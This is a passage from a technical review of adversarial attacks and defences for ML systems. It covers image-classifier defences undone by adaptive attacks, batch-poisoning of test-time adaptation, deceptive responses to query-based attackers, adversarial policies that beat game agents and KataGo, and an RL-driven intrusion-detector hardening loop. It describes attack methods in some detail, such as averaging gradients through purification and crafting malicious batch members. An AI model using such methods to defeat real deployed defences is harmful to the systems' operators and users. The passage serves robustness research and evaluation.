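| Corrects activations | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Makes predictions on two altered copies agree | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Makes the image look clean to a jointly trained detector | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
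| Adds noise, then removes it with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

The attacker could change each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by up to 8/255 (about 0.03), or by up to 2/255 for the defence that corrects activations. The "reported" 34.5% for that defence comes from a replication by Croce and colleagues, whereas its designers had claimed 50%.

The last four defences lost between 52% and 93% of their reported accuracy. They still did better than the undefended classifiers, which had almost no resistance to attack. The first five started from classifiers that adversarial training had already made robust, and none improved on those classifiers.

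The defences also require a lot of computation. A classifier that needs 10 milliseconds per image would need more than five seconds with the slowest defence. This makes a service easier to overload, because the defender must do 518 times as much computation for each image an attacker submits. Croce and colleagues suggest that heavy computation could be an advantage if it forced attackers to do even more, but none of the nine defences achieved this.

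### Fitting the attack to the defence

The third defence in the table alters the image to make the classifier more confident in its first answer. This almost never changes the answer, so it can rarely correct a mistake. But it makes the loss nearly flat around the image, so an attack that follows gradients has no clear direction to move in. This is a clear case of gradient masking, because when Croce and colleagues switched to an attack that uses only the predicted label, with 10,000 queries per image, accuracy fell to 66.6% both with and without the defence.

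Other defences needed different attacks. One corrects each image to make the classifier's predictions on two altered copies agree. It runs five correction steps at each of eleven strengths and keeps the best result. Its designers had tested it with one-step attacks prepared on the undefended classifier. Croce and colleagues instead averaged the gradients from all the intermediate images, which pushed the whole series of corrections towards a wrong answer. This attack reduced accuracy from 51% to 3.7%.

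For the defence that adds and removes noise, the designers had calculated gradients as if the cleaning step left the image unchanged. Croce and colleagues calculated them through the cleaning step itself and averaged them over 200 random runs, a technique called expectation over transformation. Accuracy fell from 69.7% to 33.7%.

Some of the results were inflated for the much simpler reason that most of the "attacked" images were unaltered. Several designers had run AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, on the undefended classifier and passed the resulting images to the defended one. AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to fool a classifier, and it failed on most images because the undefended classifier was already robust. The classifier with the stable-state layer scored 60.9% on these images, but only 52.2% when Croce and colleagues gave it the strongest altered version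 of every image.

### Weaker with the defence than without it

Accuracy under attack was lower with the defence than without it in four of the five cases that began with a robust classifier. The clearest case is the separate detector, which lowered accuracy from 49.3% to 43.8%. At least 55 of the 1,000 test images therefore resisted attack on the plain classifier but failed once the defence was added. By the paired comparison described earlier, these failures are introduced weaknesses, provided that no stronger attack would have broken the plain classifier on the same images.

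The other three drops were between 1 and 2 points, too small to show much about the designs in general. Croce and colleagues tested three robust classifiers with the defence that raises the loss over all labels. The defence weakened one by 2 points and left the other two almost unchanged.

Work since 2022 has also lowered the accuracy figures for newer designs. Diffusion purification adds noise to an image, then removes it over many small steps with an image-generating model. Calculating an exact gradient requires working back through every step, and storing all the steps takes more memory than most researchers have, so earlier tests used approximations. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, saved only the intermediate images and recalculated each step as needed. Under attacks using exact gradients, DiffPure,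 a well-known diffusion defence, had an accuracy of 42.75% on CIFAR-10, compared with the 70.64% its designers reported. A related defence, which cleans images with an energy-based model, scored 6.08%.

DiffPure still helps. The undefended network in Croce and colleagues' test of the noise-removing defence had the same architecture and scored 0%.

Du and colleagues also found that random defences can make an attack look stronger than it is. An earlier attack had reportedly cut DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%, but they measured 61.57% when they put each of the attack's images through 50 cleaning runs. The earlier figure was lower because that test counted a success as soon as one random run gave a wrong answer. One wrong run is enough for an attacker if the system runs once per submission and lets people resubmit an image, but not if it averages many runs before answering.

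Cleaning methods that need little compute also fail against attackers who know about them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests defences for AI agents that work with web-shop pages. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% against attackers who did not know about the defence and 8.3% against attackers who did. With added random noise, it fell from 39.6% to 12.1%.

### When one person's images change another's results

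All of these attacks alter the image that the attacker wants misclassified. If a classifier adapts to a whole batch of images at once, an attacker can also change how it classifies other people's images.

Test-time adaptation was designed for ordinary changes in data, such as snow or camera noise, and some defences against adversarial examples use the same mechanism. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each activation $z$ to

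$$z' = \frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are a mean and a standard deviation. A static network uses values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ stored during training. With test-time adaptation, the network recalculates them from the current batch, so if every image is darker because of bad weather, the rescaling removes the shift.

The recalculation also makes each prediction depend on the rest of the batch. Suppose that 20 harmless images have activations with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. An image with an activation of 5 gets a rescaled value of (5 − 4)/2 = +0.5. An attacker then replaces one of the other images with one whose activation is 44. If the remaining 19 still have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, the batch mean rises to 6 and the standard deviation to about 8.9. The image with an activation of 5 now gets (5 − 6)/8.9 = −0.11, so the next layer receives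 a value with the opposite sign even though the image is unchanged.

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) turned this into an attack in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*. In each trial, they picked one harmless image and one wrong label at random, then optimised a few malicious images in the same batch of 200 to make the network give the harmless image that label. They measured how often this worked across six adaptation methods. CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C are versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with added noise, blur, weather effects and similar damage.

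| Images | Malicious images in a batch of 200 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 5 | 58–81% |
| ImageNet-C | 10 | 93–99% |
| ImageNet-C | 20 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 | 23–26% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 | 83–93% |

The attacker can also try to cause errors across all the harmless images in a batch. When the classifier adapted by the simplest method, which only recalculates $\mu$ and $\sigma$, 20 malicious images raised the error rate on the harmless ImageNet-C images from 48% to 79%. A less noticeable version of the attack changed the target's label in more than 75% of CIFAR-10-C trials while lowering accuracy on the other harmless images by only about 2 points.

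Adaptation introduces this weakness, because a static network classifies each image separately and no image in the batch can affect another. Retraining on live data exposes a system to a slower version of the same problem. However, the experiments assumed a powerful attacker who has a copy of the network and can see everyone else's images in the batch before choosing the malicious ones.

### Limiting the influence of a batch

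Wu and colleagues tried several countermeasures. One mixes the stored statistics, which an attacker cannot change, with those of the current batch:

$$\bar\mu = \tau\mu_{\text{stored}} + (1-\tau)\mu_{\text{batch}}, \qquad \bar\sigma^2 = \tau\sigma^2_{\text{stored}} + (1-\tau)\sigma^2_{\text{batch}}$$

The network adapts fully when $\tau = 0$ and not at all when $\tau = 1$. In the example above, if the stored mean and standard deviation are also 4 and 2, setting $\tau$ to 0.6 gives the harmless image a value of about +0.03. This restores the positive sign, but the value is still far from +0.5.

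On ImageNet-C, values of $\tau$ up to 0.6 reduced accuracy only slightly. Setting $\tau$ to 0.6 in an adversarially trained network reduced the success rate of attacks with 20 malicious images to about 20%. Adversarial training alone lowered the success rate of attacks with 8 malicious images by about 80 percentage points, but attacks with 32 still succeeded in more than 70% of trials. Wu and colleagues also used stored statistics only in the later layers, where the attack had shifted the values most. They say their mitigations do not solve the problem, because an attacker can add more images.

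*MedBN* (2024) replaces the batch mean with the median. One extreme image can shift the mean by any amount, but it can shift the median only to a neighbouring value. This change consistently made existing adaptation methods more resistant to malicious images. The protection is limited, because an attacker who controls half the batch also controls the median.

The original attack may not be realistic. Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that earlier studies overstated the risk by giving attackers too much access. Under tighter assumptions, they found adaptation methods more robust than previously believed, but they also designed an effective attack that does not need access to the harmless images.

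Attacks have since become harder to notice. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes an attack that causes errors only on inputs carrying the attacker's trigger. Predictions on other inputs look normal, so an operator who watches overall accuracy would see little wrong. The effect resembles a backdoor, but the attacker does not tamper with the training data.

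### Learning how to answer a prober

A system can also adapt its answers. Many attackers have no copy of the classifier and learn about it by sending queries. For example, an attacker who wants a photograph of a dog labelled as a cat can start from a photograph of a cat and change it gradually towards the dog, checking after each change that the label is still "cat". The final image looks like the dog but is labelled "cat". This attack doesn't need gradients or confidence scores, but it depends on the system reporting the classifier's actual labels.

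Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023), in *The Adaptive Arms Race*, trained a defender to give false answers. When a query looks like part of an attack, the defender returns the classifier's second choice of label. A separate network compresses each image into a description that stays similar when someone rotates or crops the image. The defender draws a sphere around the description of the last query it judged hostile, and treats a new query as hostile if its description falls inside.

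Reinforcement learning controls both sides.

| | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| State | Queries used, distance still to cover, recent progress | 64 numbers that summarise how the new query differs from the last 25 judged hostile |
| Action | Three or four settings, such as step size, and sometimes rotations, crops and other changes to disguise a query | The radius of the sphere, from 0 to 1 |
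| Reward | Mainly for getting closer to the original image | For catching hostile queries and answering harmless ones correctly |

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tried several rewards. One gives the defender $h - z$ for a hostile query, where $h$ is the chosen radius and $z$ is the query's distance from the centre. This is positive exactly when the query falls inside the sphere. A harmless query earns $1 - h$ if the answer is correct and −1 if it is wrong. A larger radius therefore earns more on hostile queries and less on harmless ones. Half of the training queries were hostile, so these two effects cancelled on average. The defender could gain only by choosing a large radius for suspicious queries and a small one for the rest.

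The group tested two existing attacks on 100 pairs of CIFAR-10 images. BAGS makes guided random changes, while HSJA uses most of its queries to estimate the best direction. An attack succeeded if the total change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values) was at most 3 after 5,000 queries. The total change started at about 20 on average.

| Attacker | Defender | BAGS success | HSJA success |
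|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None | 5% | 100% |
| Learning | None | 100% | 100% |
| Fixed | Fixed radius | 0% | 7% |
| Learning | Fixed radius | 93% | 85% |
| Fixed | Learning | 0% | 0% |
| Learning | Trained, then frozen | 30% | 2% |
| Trained, then frozen | Learning | 0% | 0% |
| Learning | Learning, best case for attacker | 5% | 23% |
| Learning | Learning, best case for defender | 0% | 1% |

A test with only the fixed attacks would have made the fixed radius look excellent, but attackers that could learn beat it most of the time. Learning also changed which attack was more dangerous. BAGS was nearly useless with its default settings, but after training it did better than HSJA against the fixed radius.

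The next rows resemble the chase between attacker and defender described earlier. BAGS succeeded in 0% of cases against the learning defender, 30% after BAGS trained against a frozen copy of that defender, and 0% after the defender retrained. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues report that these swings eventually level off, but note that the usual convergence guarantees do not hold when both sides learn at once. The last two rows differ only in the rewards and training settings. With HSJA, that difference changed the success rate from 1% to 23%, so testing a single training run could easily mislead a defender. On MNIST, the attacker's highest success rate was 36%.

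The defender also performed poorly on an attack it had not been trained against. OARS is a set of earlier attacks that adjust to a defence's responses. Its version of HSJA succeeded 50% of the time against the trained defender, at least as often as against Blacklight, an earlier defence that rejects similar queries. Retraining the defender against OARS cut this rate to 5%.

False answers sometimes reach legitimate users. On the ordinarily trained classifier, accuracy on harmless queries was 91.7% without the defence, and between 90.5% and 91.0% with a trained defender and no attack under way. That is about one extra wrong answer per hundred queries. Users would notice if a query were rejected, but they get no warning that an answer is false.

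An attacker might be able to make the defence give more false answers to legitimate users, because it does not keep separate records for each user and anyone's queries can move the sphere. Someone who knew roughly which images a company submits could send similar ones in a suspicious pattern, and the company might then get false answers. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues drew their harmless queries at random and did not test this. The defence also leaves some existing weaknesses in place. Some attacks still succeed, and it was never meant to stop attacks prepared on another classifier, which need no probing.

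### Classifiers trained by reward

In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to train the classifier itself. The resulting defence is static, but gradient masking is a more pressing question for it than for any of the defences above.

The image is the state, and the choice of label is the action. The reward is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. Training picks a label uniformly at random half the time and samples from the classifier's probabilities the other half. Only correct picks change the classifier. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of $p$, then with ten classes training picks that label with probability $0.5p + 0.05$. The average update is therefore the ordinary supervised update multiplied by this probability. An image with $p = 0.9$ gets a weight of 0.5,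 while one with $p = 0.1$ gets 0.1, so training puts less weight on images that the classifier is less likely to label correctly.

In the main result, on CIFAR-10 with a six-layer network, accuracy under PGD rose from 5% to 56%, while accuracy on clean images fell by only about 2 points. Zou and colleagues attribute the gain to changes in the gradients. On the ordinary classifier, successive attack steps pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. On the reward-trained classifier, the similarity was about −0.2, so the steps partly undid one another. Its gradients were also about a sixth as large.

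They support this with a bound on how much an attack can raise the loss $J$ in $\tau$ steps:

$$J(x_\tau) - J(x_0) \le \alpha\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\lVert g_t\rVert + \frac{L\alpha^2}{2}\tau$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$, and $L$ limits how quickly the gradient can change. Small gradients slow this attack down, but the bound covers only the path that PGD takes, and a harmful change may lie off that path.

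### Robustness or gradient masking?

The paper's other experiments answer the question for plain reward training. "Adversarial" in the table means that Zou and colleagues added adversarial training.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | Reward | Ordinary, adversarial | Reward, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, total change up to 7.0 | 5% | 56% | 5% | 49% |
| PGD, each value up to 8/255 | 13% | 16% | 25% | 38% |
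| PGD, each value up to 16/255 | 0.3% | 4% | 1% | 8% |
| Images made on the ordinary classifier, total change up to 7.0 | 6% | 8% | 10% | 31% |
| AutoAttack, final figure | 12% | 12% | 20% | 32% |

The fourth row is direct evidence of masking. Images made to fool the ordinary classifier, with the same limit of 7.0, reduced the reward-trained classifier's accuracy to 8%. Harmful images therefore existed within that limit, but PGD failed to find them when it followed the reward-trained classifier's own gradients.

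The third row gives an even lower ceiling. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values. If none of them changes by more than 16/255, the total change is at most

$$\frac{16}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 3.5$$

which is well within the limit of 7.0. Every image in the third row would therefore have been allowed in the first. Since those images reduced the reward-trained classifier to 4%, its real accuracy at the larger limit can be no higher than about 4%, and the 56% measures how badly PGD performed. The same reasoning turns the 49% in the last column into at most 8%.

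The limit of 7.0 should itself have prompted suspicion. Croce and colleagues used a limit of 0.5 for total change on CIFAR-10, and a strong adversarially trained classifier scored 59% at that limit. A plain classifier should not do almost as well against changes 14 times as large. Zou and colleagues also report that an ordinary ResNet-18 with no defence kept 46% accuracy at 7.0, which they attribute to its architecture. A failing attack is a more likely explanation, because Croce and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a similar ordinary network, ResNet-20, to 0% by changing each value by no more than 2/255.

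AutoAttack's final stage, Square, searches at random and needs no gradients. It left both plain classifiers at 12%. AutoAttack's second and third figures are identical for every classifier on all three image collections, which suggests that each stage ran only on the images that had survived the earlier stages. If so, Square's result is not a fully independent check. Square itself then contributed 2 or 3 points for every classifier, which is no sign of extra masking in the reward-trained ones.

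Zou and colleagues reach much the same conclusion about plain reward training. They write that it hides harmful changes from gradient attacks without removing them. In this report's terms, the training leaves a residual weakness that it causes one popular test to miss.

The evidence is stronger for the combination with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, it beat ordinary adversarial training by 13 points under both PGD at 8/255 and AutoAttack, and by 21 points on the transferred images, which do not depend on its gradients. The advantage nearly disappeared on the harder ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where accuracy under AutoAttack was 8.9% with the combined method and 8.1% with ordinary adversarial training. The combined method also lowered accuracy on clean ImageNet-100 images from 58% to 46%.

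Even the CIFAR-10 gain may have little to do with rewards. Zou and colleagues trained their reward-based classifiers for 2,000 passes through the data and the ordinary ones for 100. For the plain versions, this took about 300 and 20 minutes respectively. The combined method therefore had 20 times as many passes to learn from adversarial examples. A fair comparison would give ordinary adversarial training the same number of passes.

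## Repairing game-playing agents after opponents learn to exploit them

Unlike the image classifiers in the previous section, a game-playing agent makes hundreds of decisions in a row, and its opponent partly controls what it sees just by moving. An attacker who plays the opponent can therefore mislead the agent without directly altering any pixels or sensor readings. An adversarial policy is a policy trained to make one particular agent fail in this way.

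Games also make repairs easy to judge, because researchers can count wins. They can test a repaired agent against the old attacker, a newly trained attacker and a normal opponent, and its win rate often differs between them.

### An opponent that wins by lying down

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked agents in simulated contests between humanoid robots. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had learned by self-play over at least 680 million time steps. The group froze the runner so that it no longer learned, then trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, rewarding the blocker for wins and penalising it for losses and draws. A frozen runner is in effect part of the environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning can search for ways to make it lose. The new blocker had to play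 against the runner but did not need access to its network.

The resulting blocker drops to the ground in a contorted pose and never stands up, and the runner falls over without contact. This blocker won 86% of games, while the normal blocker won 47%. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1%, so unfamiliar behaviour alone does not explain the result.

The group then hid the blocker from the runner by replacing the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical starting position. They also retrained the runner against a random mix of the adversary and the normal blocker. The table shows how often each opponent won.

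| Runner | Adversary wins | Normal blocker wins |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86% | 47% |
| Cannot see the blocker | 1% | 78% |
| Retrained against both | about 10% | 57% |

The blind runner almost always beat the adversary, so the attack must work through what the runner sees. But blindness also introduced a weakness, because the runner lost much more often to a normal blocker. Whether blindness helps overall depends on how often the runner faces the adversary. If a share $q$ of games are against the adversary, the opponent wins $86q + 47(1-q)$ percent of games against the original runner and $q + 78(1-q)$ percent against the blind one. These are equal at $q \approx 0.27$, so blindness reduces losses overall only if more than about 27% of games are against the adversary.

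Retraining the runner against the adversary alone also cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against the normal blocker, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Mixing normal games into the retraining reduced the forgetting but didn't eliminate it.

Neither kind of retraining stopped new attackers. Gleave and colleagues trained new blockers against the repaired runners, and the new blockers won at least as often as the first adversary had. They lay on the ground and tripped the runner, whereas the first adversary had won without touching it. The new blockers also beat the original runner, so the repair had left an existing weakness unfixed. Because the repair did force the attacker to make physical contact, Gleave and colleagues saw reason to try the same defence on a larger scale.

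### Hiding the opponent only at critical moments

A runner might avoid most of the harm from blindness by ignoring the adversary only when the adversary is confusing it. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) used an explanation method to choose those moments. It scores time steps by how much they contributed to winning or losing, whereas the attributions in earlier sections score pixels or other input features.

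1. Record many games between the victim and the adversary, including the state and the victim's action at every time step, and note who won.
2. Use a recurrent network, which reads a sequence in order and keeps a memory of it, to summarise the game up to each step as a short list of numbers. The summary at the last step also serves to describe the whole game.
3. Feed the summaries into a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. It gives each step $t$ a value $F_t$ by combining comparisons between individual steps with comparisons between whole games.
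4. Predict the result with a linear model. Each possible result $k$ gets the score $\sum_t w_{k,t}F_t$, and the model converts the scores into probabilities. The weight $w_{k,t}$ indicates how important step $t$ is to result $k$.
5. Find the steps with the most weight in games the victim lost.
6. Hide the adversary from the victim at those steps and let the victim's policy play as usual the rest of the time.

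The steps where the adversary collapsed to the ground received the highest weights in games the victim lost, and lower weights in games it won against the same adversary.

Hiding the adversary at the chosen steps raised the victim's win rate in You Shall Not Pass by 35.3 percentage points, averaged over three runs. The gains ranged from 8.5 to 25.4 points when four other explanation methods chose the steps. The choice of steps therefore matters, but a comparison with randomly chosen steps would show more clearly how much the explanations contribute.

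Guo and colleagues report how much their victim's win rate changed, but not the rates before and after. If their victim started near 14%, like Gleave and colleagues' runner, it ended near 49%, far below the 99% win rate of a runner that never sees the adversary.

They also report no games between the partly blinded victim and a normal opponent, so it is unclear whether the method avoids the main drawback of blindness. They do not report training a new adversary against this victim either. A new adversary could trip the runner, which does not depend on confusing it, or it might change its timing. The weights are tied to step numbers counted from the start of the game, so an adversary that collapsed a little later might do so when the victim could see it.

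New adversaries also create situations that the recorded games do not contain. Cheng and colleagues note in their survey that explanations learned from recorded games depend on the quality of those games and are limited in judging unseen states. In *StateMask*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), some of whom had earlier developed EDGE, criticise EDGE for identifying critical steps inaccurately, especially in long games. StateMask trains a second network to replace as many of the agent's actions as possible with random ones without changing its total reward. The critical steps are those where the network keeps the agent's action.

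### When a patch creates new mistakes

Guo and colleagues also used EDGE to correct ordinary mistakes. They replayed each lost game ten times with random actions at five critical steps in a row. Whenever a replay ended in a win, they stored the states and the new actions in a table. The patched agent takes the stored action when it meets a stored state and follows its old policy otherwise. This raised win rates by 1.2 to 2.9 points in three games.

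A larger table did not always help. The supplement to *EDGE* reports gains in the video game Pong of 2.8 points with ten replays per lost game, 4.8 with twenty and only 0.8 with thirty. The same state can occur in games the agent would have lost and games it would have won, so a replacement action that rescues one game can ruin another (an introduced failure). In the same study, training the policy itself on the stored actions rarely worked because the policy often forgot what it had learned before.

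A defender also needs to recognise suspicious steps during play, before the result is known. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) reuses EDGE's Gaussian process to do this. It trains the model on games from a clean environment and measures the model's uncertainty about each new step. To judge a step before the game ends, it inserts the recent suspicious steps into recorded games and averages the resulting uncertainty. Given one compromised step and one normal step, the detector ranks the compromised one as more suspicious about 86% of the time.

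PolicyGuard looks for backdoors, including ones that an opponent triggers by moving in a particular way. An adversarial policy doesn't need a backdoor, so PolicyGuard's results don't show that it would catch one. It might, because Gleave and colleagues found that their adversaries produced very unusual activations in the victim's network. But an attacker could train a new adversary to look normal to the detector.

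### How attackers beat superhuman Go programs

The humanoid agents were not very good at their games, so their weaknesses might just reflect a lack of skill. Go programs are a harder test. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, usually with 19 × 19 points, and capture stones by surrounding them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program at the time. KataGo learned by self-play and searches through possible continuations before each move. The amount of search is measured in visits, and with 4,096 visits per move KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

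The group trained attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo. An attacker could submit any position to KataGo's network and use the output to predict its reply, but could not read the network's weights.

Their first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The group then added a fixed rule that prevents KataGo from passing until passing cannot change the result. The rule stopped this attack completely and weakened KataGo only slightly. The patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one.

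But a new attacker trained against the patched program found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, called a cyclic group, and then captures it. KataGo does not respond to the threat until it is too late. This cyclic attack won all 1,048 games when the patched program played without search, and 95.7% of games when it used 4,096 visits. The attack also won 72% of games against the unpatched program with ten million visits, so the rule about passing had not created the weakness.

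KataGo's skill at Go did not protect it from an attacker that loses to amateurs. Human experts can also learn the attacker's trick and use it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

### Three attempts to defend Go programs

KataGo's developer responded to the cyclic attack by starting a small share of the program's self-play training games from hand-built positions that contained cyclic groups. This began in December 2022 with 0.08% of games and grew to a few tenths of a percent. According to the attackers' project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, a network from May 2023, even without search, beat the original cyclic attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games.

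*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One of those two alternated between training an attacker and training the defender for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The other used no training against attacks. It replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks might misjudge large groups because they combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board.

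The table shows how often the attacker won. The visits are the defender's, and every attacker used 600.

| Defence | Training against attacks | Original cyclic attack | Newly trained attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | 1 year | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| Hand-built positions, May 2024 | 1.4 years | not given | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |
| Alternating attack and defence | 9 rounds | a few percent at most | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
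| Vision transformer | none | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

Every defence nearly stopped the original attack but lost often to new ones. Most of the new attackers used variations on the cyclic attack, changing the shape of the ring or of the stones inside it. A person can defend against all these variations in the same way, by capturing the stones inside the ring in time. The networks seem to have learned to handle particular shapes without learning the general idea.

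One attacker used a different method against the December 2023 network, winning 91% of games at 512 visits by inducing KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. KataGo then needs to capture a stone back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids it. This "gift attack" was less effective when KataGo searched more. Finding out whether adversarial training introduced the weakness or it already existed would require playing the same attacker against a network from before that training.

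The vision transformer also lost to the cyclic attack, so convolutional networks cannot be the whole cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that share its blind spots. Training the attacker that beat the transformer, including the earlier attacker it started from, took more than four times as much computing as training the transformer.

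### Does repeated patching converge?

Adversarial training clearly helped KataGo at first, but there is no sign of steady progress after that. If repeated patching worked, each new attacker should win less often or need more computing than the last. At 4,096 visits, the strongest reported attackers won 97% of games against the 2022 network, 47% against the May 2023 network, 65% against the December 2023 network and 75% against the May 2024 network. The attacker that won 75% used less computing in total than the one that won 65%, so extra computing doesn't explain the increase. The networks and attackers also differ in other ways, so these four figures don't establish a reliable trend.

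In the nine-round experiment, which is a cleaner test, training made the program harder to exploit when it searched a lot but hardly helped when it searched less. Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker against the final defender, starting from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet discovered the cyclic attack. The new attacker won 81% of games when the defender searched with 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. It also learned to win most games against the defender at 256 visits sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the undefended program.

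The new attacker used 5% as much computing as the final defender, but most of the defender's total came from KataGo's ordinary training. The nine rounds added about 6,600 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). The attacker used 1,401, about a fifth of that, which is still a large advantage.

As with the image classifiers, a weak attack can make a defence look better than it is. Let $u(\alpha,\nu)$ be the average result for an attacker $\alpha$ against a defender $\nu$, and let $u^*$ be the attacker's result if both sides play perfectly. The defender's exploitability is

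$$E(\nu) = \max_{\alpha}\,u(\alpha,\nu) - u^*$$

Nobody can find the best possible attacker in a game as large as Go, so researchers train one and use its result as a lower bound on how well the best attacker would do. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did poorly against their defenders, but the attacker from round nine beat all the earlier defenders. Tseng and colleagues therefore believe the weaker attackers had merely got stuck during training. Someone who stopped the experiment after one of those weaker rounds might have concluded that the defence was working.

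### Forgetting old attacks and failing against new ones

In Go, each defender with at least 16 visits usually beat the latest attacker and all those from previous rounds, unlike the defender in the earlier cycling example, which became vulnerable to attack A again after it was retuned to attack B. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which still included games from every earlier round. A defender trained without the old games might well lose to earlier attackers again, so developers need to test each new version against earlier opponents, as OpenAI does in its language-model self-play.

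The Go defenders failed because they did not generalise from the attacks they had seen to new variants, so keeping more old games would not fix the problem. The later attackers also beat earlier defenders, which suggests that they exploited weaknesses that retraining had left in place rather than created.

The defenders lost some of their ordinary skill. The original, undefended program won 66% of games against the round-nine defender when each used 4,096 visits. The runner in You Shall Not Pass suffered a similar but more severe loss. Tseng and colleagues had accepted some loss of strength when they chose to include so many games against attackers.

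The researchers still hope that training against enough different attacks could produce a robust program, because defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing. In their experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Faster ways to find varied attacks would allow many more rounds than the nine they ran, and what would happen after a hundred is still unknown.

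*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) shows a similar pattern in robotics, with signs that the defences introduced weaknesses. Agents revise attack and defence programs for a simulated humanoid that has to reach a goal. The attacks falsify sensor readings or interfere with motor commands. The defence first checked the order of messages and whether reported positions were plausible, then added more checks and limits as new attacks appeared. Later attacks stayed just below those limits. The defences fixed specific failures, but some types of attack remained unsolved.

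The robot always reached its goal when there was no attack, with or without the defence. Without the defence, attacks stopped it in 30 of 40 runs. In 90 defended runs that used those successful attacks, the robot reached its goal 11 times. Another 30 defended runs used attacks that had failed against the undefended robot, and in these the robot reached its goal 14 times and failed 16 times. Chance may explain some of these 16 failures, but any others are weaknesses that the defence introduced.

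### What carries over from games to other systems

Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because it should favour the defender. The attacker can make only legal moves, the program is far better than any human, and playing well should not conflict with resisting attacks. They argue that if robustness is hard to achieve in Go, it will probably be harder in open-ended settings.

These experiments also favour the attacker because Tseng and colleagues let attackers play as many games as their computing allowed against a frozen copy of the defender. This is realistic for a program that anyone can download. Gleave and colleagues add that developers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then freeze it. But a company that keeps its model private can limit queries or update the model during an attack. Tseng and colleagues suggested defences that update during an attack but did not test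 any. Their defenders adapted only between attacks, so the results provide little evidence about defences that adapt continuously.

Searching longer before each move also helps protect Go programs, and it reduced one attacker's win rate from 81% to 4%. A classifier that answers immediately cannot use this defence, so the most encouraging result in Go may not apply to it.

The basic weakness also occurs outside competitive games. *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a simulated robot that moves boxes to a cart while a simulated person walks nearby. The two cannot reach each other, so the person can affect the robot only by being visible. When trained to reduce the robot's reward, the person learned to loiter near a corner, which made the robot freeze.

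A security system would be harder to repair in one respect than a Go program or a robot. All the repairs in this section start from known failures. Every loss in a game is recorded, and a robot that stops moving is easy to notice. But the developers of a security system may never find out that it missed an attack, so they would have no record of the failure to train on or explain.

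## An intrusion detector retrained against learning attackers

Developers who have no record of the attacks their intrusion detector missed can generate new ones to train it on. *Adaptive active-defense hardening of ML-based NIDS against RL-driven adversaries* (Ioannou, Christophorou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this, called the Active Defense System. It trains reinforcement-learning attackers to find malicious traffic that the detector accepts, then retrains the detector on that traffic.

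The detector reads flows, each of which summarises one exchange between two machines in numbers such as its duration, packets per second and the gaps between packets. Most of the experiments use DReLAB, a public dataset with 39 features per flow. The group took 2.58 million benign flows from it and 124,366 flows from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. DReLAB's creators had already used reinforcement learning to disguise these botnet flows, so the new attackers disguise them a second time.

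### How the loop works

1. Train a detector on past traffic.
2. Train an attacker against it. The attacker alters a botnet flow in up to ten steps. After each step it sees $P$, the detector's estimate of the probability that the flow is malicious.
3. Store the successful evasions. An optional anomaly detector, trained only on benign traffic, screens the altered flows and sends those it flags to the store.
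4. Start retraining after 20,000 evasions, or on a schedule such as once a day.
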